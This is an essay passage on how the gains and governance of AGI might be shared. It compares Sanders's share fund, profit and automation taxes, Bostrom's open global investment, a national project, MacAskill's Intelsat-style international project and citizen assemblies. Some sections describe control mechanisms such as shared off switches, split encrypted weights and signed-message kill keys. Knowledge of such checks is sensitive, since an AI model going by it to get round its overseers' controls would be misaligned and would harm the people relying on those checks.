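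American Action Forum also objects that the same owner would have representatives on the boards of competing companies. The bill forbids these representatives to coordinate the companies' behaviour, but they would all have the same goals. This could mean higher prices for customers, but it might be an advantage to people who worry about a race to build AGI, because an owner of half of every developer gains much less when one of them beats the others.

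A fund with no votes would avoid some of these problems, because it would collect dividends without influencing any company's decisions and would give politicians less to fight over. Sanders rejects this because he wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no". The fund would still depend on AI shares doing well.

### Taxes and cheap access

Governments could also leave the companies' shares alone and tax their profits. Companies would pay only once they made money, and Congress could spend the proceeds on anything. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that growth from AI should provide "the tax base for shared prosperity". He thought that if AI permanently reduced demand for workers, many people would need long-term income support, which could be funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's April paper also proposed higher capital gains taxes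 for top earners and corporate taxes on earnings from AI.

A profit tax has the same weakness as a windfall clause, since companies can report their profits in countries with low taxes. A fast-growing company may also report no profit for years. OpenAI also suggested taxing automated work to replace the money governments lose when machines take over jobs. In the United States, an employee on $60,000 a year and their employer together pay about $9,200 in payroll taxes. If software does the job, the government loses that money along with the employee's income tax.

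A tax on replacing workers with machines is hard to apply because someone must decide when a machine has replaced a worker. An insurer that dismisses 500 clerks would clearly owe the tax. A new insurer that uses AI from the start never had any clerks, so it might owe nothing and undercut the older company. A tax on all automation would avoid this problem but would also fall on tools that make workers more productive.

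Cheap or free access to AI gives people a service instead of money. The developer usually funds it from other customers' payments or advertising, and people benefit immediately. OpenAI's paper compares access to AI with literacy and electricity. It also suggests that not everyone needs the most powerful models, as long as everyone can get a useful, affordable one.

Free access already reaches people in other countries better than any of the funds do. Many of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States, and the OpenAI Foundation has published work on AI forecasts for smallholder farmers. But about two billion people were still offline in 2025, and a developer can weaken or withdraw a free product at any time. Free access also can't replace a wage. A better weather forecast may raise a farmer's income, but a translator whose clients have replaced her with a free chatbot doesn't recover her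 lost income by having the same chatbot.

### What each person would get

These sums are easier to compare when divided by the number of people who might receive them. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion voluntarily gave the American government 2% of its shares, worth $60 billion. That is about $175 for each American, or $7 for each person on Earth. The table shows the amounts per person for the other proposals, using today's populations.

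| | Total | Per American | Per person on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI Foundation's pledge | $25 billion | $73 | $3 |
| 2% of a $3 trillion company | $60 billion | $175 | $7 |
| Sanders's fund, one year's payout | $350 billion | $1,020 | $42 |
| The windfall example, one year's payment (2010 dollars) | $488 billion | $1,430 | $59 |
| Sanders's fund, all its shares | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $840 |

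The pledge and the 2% stake are one-time amounts. If the government kept the stake and it paid 5% a year, each American would get about $9 annually, so a small voluntary stake would do little for someone who had lost a job. Even a half stake in every large AI company would not replace a salary at 2026 valuations, although it might if the companies became many times more valuable.

The amounts per American are about 24 times the amounts per person on Earth. Leddy reports that Sanders told the Senate in June that since AI is built on humanity's knowledge, the wealth it generates "must benefit humanity". His bill would pay only people in America, but the writers whose books went into the training data live all over the world, so his argument supports a wider payout than he proposes.

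He has practical reasons for the limit. Congress can tax American companies, and its members answer to American voters, who might not support a tax that mostly paid foreigners. Other countries could set up their own funds, but few of them have a leading AI developer to tax. Countries with savings can buy shares in the developers, as Norway's fund does with companies around the world. Poorer countries could tax sales of AI to their residents, as Britain has taxed the local revenue of large search engines and social networks since 2020. Such a tax would raise little where few people can afford to pay for AI.

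The windfall clause is the main proposal for sharing the gains across borders. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that money goes further in poor countries, and that governments would have less reason to fight over AI if everyone expected to share in the gains. According to *Democratising AI*, one aim of sharing profits is to avoid widening the gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag behind. No company or government has yet agreed to pay for this.

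A national fund could share some of the gains with the world's poorest people. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. If Sanders's fund could pay out $350 billion a year and sent a tenth of it to them, each would receive about $43 a year, and each American would receive about $100 less.

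## Who should decide

Congress would decide whether an American fund sent any money abroad, and the world's poorest people can't elect its members. They also have no say in whether OpenAI or Anthropic builds AGI. The same people don't have to make both decisions.

One decision is what a developer builds and releases, and another is how to share the gains from AGI. Whether to release a model may depend on a strange safety test result that few people can interpret, and somebody may have to act on it within days. Release can also be permanent, because a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't get them back. Sharing the gains raises questions such as whether a translator who has lost her job should get more than a farmer in Burkina Faso, and people can have a view on that without understanding neural networks. A government can take a year to choose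 a formula for dividing the money, and can change it if it works badly.

The decisions do overlap. A developer that sets a price also affects who benefits, and a powerful enough developer could ignore any decision about sharing. But somebody who is well placed to make one decision may be badly placed to make the other. Four tests help to compare the candidates:

- Consent: did the people affected agree, or can they at least choose and dismiss whoever decides for them?
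- Competence: do the people deciding understand the technology, and can they act in time?
- Adoption: would those who control the technology now accept the arrangement?
- Correction: if the people deciding make a mistake, can anyone reverse it or replace them?

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, illustrate the problem of consent with a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the risk from superintelligence. Sharing the benefits, as they propose, would compensate her without getting her consent, much as a factory might pay villagers for polluting their river without ever asking them. Getting literal consent from all eight billion people is impossible because any one of them could stop the project, so in practice the test is whether people are represented in the decision.

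Bostrom and colleagues also give a selfish reason to spread power widely. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

### Founders and charity trustees

The case for leaving release decisions to a company's leaders is mostly about speed. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, compares fast AI development to a military campaign, which depends on commanders in the field because nobody can run it by issuing regulations. He argues that the faster the technology moves, the more the outcome will depend on the values and competence of a few people in key positions.

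Outsiders did not choose Anthropic's founders and can't remove them, which is a reason to worry about who the founders are. Barkett points out that hardly anyone outside a few companies can see what the newest systems do, which gives those companies unusual authority to say what the technology means. The founders' advantage in judging a release therefore comes partly from information they keep to themselves, and outsiders with full access might judge it just as well. Founders have no such advantage in deciding how to share the gains, because knowing how to train a model doesn't help anyone choose between paying a dividend and funding a clinic.

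Founders do pass the adoption test, since they are already in charge. They also deal with heads of government. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined G7 leaders at their June 2026 summit, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*.

Charity trustees have a better claim to act for everyone because the law obliges them to put the public first. *Not For Private Gain* makes this argument most fully. A board of trustees with independent members and technical staff could be well placed to hold back a dangerous model.

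Trustees usually choose their own successors, and the people they serve can't vote them out. If OpenAI's trustees fail, the attorneys general of Delaware and California have to step in. Voters in those states elect the attorneys general, but the two states together have about 40 million people, or 0.5% of the humanity that the OpenAI Foundation is supposed to benefit.

### Shareholders worldwide

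Bostrom proposes open global investment, which would let as many people as possible buy shares in the companies that build AGI. He doesn't claim much confidence in it, and he presents it as an improved version of what already exists.

Under **wide shareholding**, anyone in the world could buy shares, including foreign governments and America's rivals, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest. The shares could be in one company or several.

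To protect against expropriation, the host government, probably the United States, would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could make this promise credible by putting some of its data centres abroad. It could also give several countries cryptographic keys, so that its data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending a signed message.

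Under stronger corporate governance, the board would meet more often than an ordinary company's and have its own resources for checking on the business. The company could be a public benefit corporation.

If a company developed AGI, the host government could still ban a product, vet staff, or stop the company from developing more advanced models until it met safety standards. The company and the government could each stop a dangerous system. Bostrom calls this a "dual veto" and contrasts it with a state project, where only the government would have to approve.

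Bostrom favours shares partly because property law is old and well tested, unlike a new institution for AGI. He also expects powerful people who own shares to defend the arrangement. If Chinese investors owned part of an American AGI company, China might have slightly less reason to race or sabotage it. The model is easy to adopt because it requires so little of the companies. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 has already moved the world closer to it.

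#### The inequality figure

Bostrom argues that global shareholding would be fairer than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything.

The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2*B*, where *B* is the area under a curve showing the share that the poorest 10%, 20% and so on of the world's people own between them. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, owned the project equally and everyone else owned nothing, the curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under it would be a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so *B* would be 0.021 and the Gini coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

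Bostrom estimates that the Gini coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. It would be 0.92 if 8% of people owned all the shares equally, so by this measure global shareholding includes about twice as many people as a project owned by all Americans. The estimate is rough because he adjusted a figure for all wealth, and it covers the whole stock market rather than AI companies. He is still probably right that shareholding would spread the money more widely, especially since many countries would tax their own shareholders' gains.

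He applies the same figure to influence, where it is much less convincing. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth and probably at least half of its shares. If each share had one vote, about 60 million adults could outvote everyone else, whereas a majority on a state project in which every American adult had one vote would require more than 130 million people.

Special shares make voting power more unequal. Suppose seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, as Anthropic's do in a general vote, and the other votes are spread as unequally as the world's shares (a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92). The Gini coefficient for votes is then 0.95 to 0.96 (1 − 0.499 × 0.10 to 1 − 0.499 × 0.08).

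| Who holds the votes | Gini coefficient | Fewest adults who could win a vote |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans equally | 0.96 | Over 130 million |
| Shareholders worldwide, one vote per share | 0.90 to 0.92 | About 60 million |
| The same, but seven founders hold 50.1% | 0.95 to 0.96 | 7 |

The coefficient is nearly the same for a whole nation with equal votes as for seven people who win every general vote, so it is a poor guide to who is in control. Bostrom's own illustration would also let a small group control the votes. He suggests that some shares could carry one vote and others 1,000, and that founders might get the 1,000-vote shares. Founders who owned one share in a thousand would then have just over half the votes. He says that these numbers are only examples and that votes should ideally be spread widely too, but his model doesn't require them to be.

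#### Objections to open global investment

Readers raised several objections when the forum LessWrong republished Bostrom's paper in August 2025. The computer scientist Wei Dai objected to rewarding the founders and early investors of AGI companies, who in his view had made human extinction more likely. He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he did not want to contribute to that risk, and the company was worth 1,750 times as much after its first day of trading.

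Bostrom answered that people had invested under the existing rules, so society should be reluctant to confiscate their gains afterwards. Society could still tax them more, and he suggested an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, but a tax approaching 100% would be incompatible with his model. Senator Sanders's bill to take half the shares of AI companies would presumably be incompatible too. The model has a weakness on the correction test, because the promises that reassure investors would also make it harder for a later government to change an unfair distribution.

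Another reader argued that the profit motive corrupts companies, as it did in the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. Bostrom replied that officials and charity executives also misuse their positions, so a critic would need to show that companies are worse. That is a reasonable reply, but tobacco companies hid evidence of harm because it threatened their sales, and an official with no product to sell would not have had that reason.

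A third reader pointed out that investors in China have weaker legal protection. Bostrom agreed that this made the model less likely there, but not less desirable.

The sharpest disagreement was about consent. One reader wrote that he would refuse to gamble humanity's survival even at odds of 99 to 1, and that nobody had asked the people whose lives were at stake. Bostrom answered that if AGI did what people wanted, it could extend lives enormously, so even a small chance of success might raise a person's life expectancy. He also said his paper was about how to govern AGI's development, not whether to develop it. His calculation might persuade someone to accept the gamble, but it doesn't entitle anyone else to accept it for them. Someone who thinks nobody should build AGI can't prevent it by buying shares either, because they would have only a few votes.

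### A national government

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI by about 2028, much as it had run the Manhattan Project. He thought that private laboratories couldn't protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and that a technology with such military power belonged under an established chain of command rather than a chief executive.

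A democratic government has a better claim to represent people than a company does. Voters can dismiss it, and it can both restrain a developer and distribute the money from AGI. But Bostrom points out that an American project would exclude 95.8% of humanity from ownership and influence. It might not give the other 4.2% much say either, since voters can't correct a mistake that the government keeps secret. Only a few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, then vice-president, did not learn of it until Franklin Roosevelt died and he became president.

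By automating the police, the armed forces and intelligence work, AGI could make it easier for a leader to stay in power illegally. Such a leader now needs thousands of people to obey, some of whom may refuse orders that machines might carry out. Privately owned AGI carries a similar danger, but a would-be dictator would have to control both the company and the state.

A government might also lack the competence to develop AGI. When Bostrom wrote in 2025, no government was publicly known to be running a frontier AI project, so a state project would have to hire or take over the companies' staff. Many of them might leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

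A government can get much of the control over AI developers that ownership would give it without owning them. Bostrom describes how the United States supervises shareholder-owned arms makers such as Lockheed Martin. The government is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, places its employees in their plants, and can order them to put its contracts first. If it treated AI developers the same way, nationalising them would mainly add a claim on their profits, which it could also get through taxes.

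Government oversight depends on the state staying stronger than the companies. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, almost 70% expected leading AI laboratories to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035, and three-quarters expected non-state actors to gain leverage over the state. One of their main fears was regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the officials who are meant to supervise them.

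### An international project modelled on Intelsat

The philosopher Will MacAskill wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded in 1964. Members invested money, paid to use the satellites and received a return. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent by 1969.

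The history of the satellite network Intelsat bears on whether a company should control a new technology. The American telephone company AT&T had planned a network of its own, but it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries because most international calls ran between the United States and Europe. Its design also needed expensive ground stations. The US government wanted a network that covered the whole world, and Intelsat chose satellites that made that easier. But the government's motive was largely to win influence in the Cold War, and support faded when the Cold War ended. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

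#### How the AGI version would work

MacAskill's project would aim to develop advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity" and prevent destructive uses. The founding members would be the United States and about eight allies: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with it, and countries essential for making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later.

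Members would agree not to train very large models outside the project without permission. The project would hire one or more companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. It would still sell AGI and pay its owners a profit.

| Who would own it | Share |
|---|---|
| The United States | 52% |
| The other founding members together | 15% |
| All countries that follow the rules | 10% |
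| Later buyers, including companies and individuals | 23% |

Half of the 10% of profits would be split equally between countries, and the other half by population. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9% of total profits without paying anything. Countries that broke the rules would get nothing and lose all trade in AI.

Votes would be based on ownership, except that companies and individuals would have no vote. An ordinary decision would need a majority, which the United States would have by itself. A major decision, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

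With nine founders, any four of America's allies could block a major decision. That rule protects them better than their votes do, because if companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, enough to reach two-thirds alone.

MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States ignores the rules. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and each founder's leaders could shut them all down. The project would encrypt its models' weights and divide them between the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. The AI should not be loyal to any one country or person. MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject shared off switches, and offers a weaker version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

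#### Objections to the project

One reader of MacAskill's proposal objected that it amounts to a permanent dictatorship by a few rich countries. The founding countries would together hold 67% of the votes, just enough to pass anything even if the rest of the world were opposed. MacAskill concedes that the membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but he doubts that the United States would accept less power.

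The draft treaty doesn't have to be permanent, because members would negotiate a new one within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's members did this successfully, agreeing new terms that took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. But everyone in the 1960s expected America's lead in satellites to shrink. If AGI widened America's lead, the United States would have less reason to give up votes.

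Other readers doubted that the project could start. One compared it to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which failed once a nuclear race with the Soviet Union had begun. MacAskill thinks the United States might join to share the cost and secure its supply of chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes some of the machines needed to produce the best chips, and allies could threaten to withhold those machines. He admits that such threats look unlikely today, but expects countries to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and fear losing all their power.

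MacAskill thinks a single project would have more time for safety because it wouldn't have close rivals, but he worries that it would concentrate power. A reader replied that private development might concentrate it even more if one company pulled ahead. MacAskill still considers a single project the best feasible option, but he has become more hesitant, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI safe.

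Bostrom's main objection is that the United States might break its word. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would go on cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but in 1946 Congress ended that cooperation. In American courts, a new act of Congress overrides an older treaty. Bostrom argues that shareholders are safer because even foreign owners have a constitutional right to compensation if the government takes their property.

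But compensation doesn't restore control. Bostrom gives the example of the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the United States guaranteed to the Sioux by treaty in 1868 and seized after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the seizure was an illegal taking and awarded the Sioux about $100 million. They have refused the money because they want the land. If the United States seized an AGI company, foreign shareholders might likewise be compensated but lose their votes.

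### The public

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that assemblies of citizens chosen by lot should make many of the decisions that elected politicians make now. A random sample looks more like the public than a parliament does, and its members don't need to raise money or win re-election. They hear from experts, discuss the issue in small groups and then vote.

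An assembly could be a good way to obtain public consent. It suits the question of how to share the gains from AGI, since its members could spend months weighing a dividend against foreign aid. It is less suited to urgent decisions about releasing a model, but it could set limits in advance, such as how much risk of disaster is acceptable, and leave specialists to judge whether a model is within them.

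#### What developers and governments have tried

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The resulting rules overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. Anthropic trained a model on them and found that it performed about as well as one trained on the company's rules and showed less social bias. Anthropic did not release the model as a product, but later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to Claude's rules.

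The same year, Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and said the results would not be binding for the time being. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries and changed some of its rules for ChatGPT in response. Belgium's government asked 60 randomly chosen residents to advise on AI policy in early 2024.

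The organisers of these exercises kept the right to ignore the results, and none of the exercises let participants decide whether to build or release a more powerful system. Assemblies can have more authority. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country relax its ban on abortion. Parliament put the question to a referendum the next year, and two-thirds of voters agreed. The assembly's advice wasn't binding either, but politicians had promised to respond to it, and the whole electorate had the final say. No equivalent body exists for the world, and a company would have much more to lose from an assembly's verdict on its next model than from its advice on how a chatbot should behave.

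#### What polls have found

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they "would trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The survey was weighted to match the adult population. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose one of the options, more than half picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. Private companies and the American government each had moderate support.

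Sargent and colleagues count "none of the above" as no opinion, though some people may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. The preference for partnerships is striking because 72% of the sample had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. The more people cared about monitoring AI, the more they favoured a multinational partnership and the less they favoured private companies.

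The Future of Life Institute worded the question differently in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of another 2,000 American adults that autumn, asking who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI". International scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a very close second, according to the institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. Independent scientific organisations came third and the companies building the technology fourth, though people who knew least about what AI can do put the companies first. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and respondents read a description of the technology's benefits and risks before answering, which may have made them more cautious.

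More Americans agree on the conditions for building AGI than on who should control it. In June 2026 another advocacy group polled 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, and 82% said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show it can be controlled. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that voters preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one.

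All three polls surveyed only Americans, so they leave out the same 95.8% of humanity that a national project would. They also provide little evidence about nonprofit control. Sargent and colleagues did not offer a charity as an answer, so anyone who wanted one to run AGI would have had to choose "none of the above".
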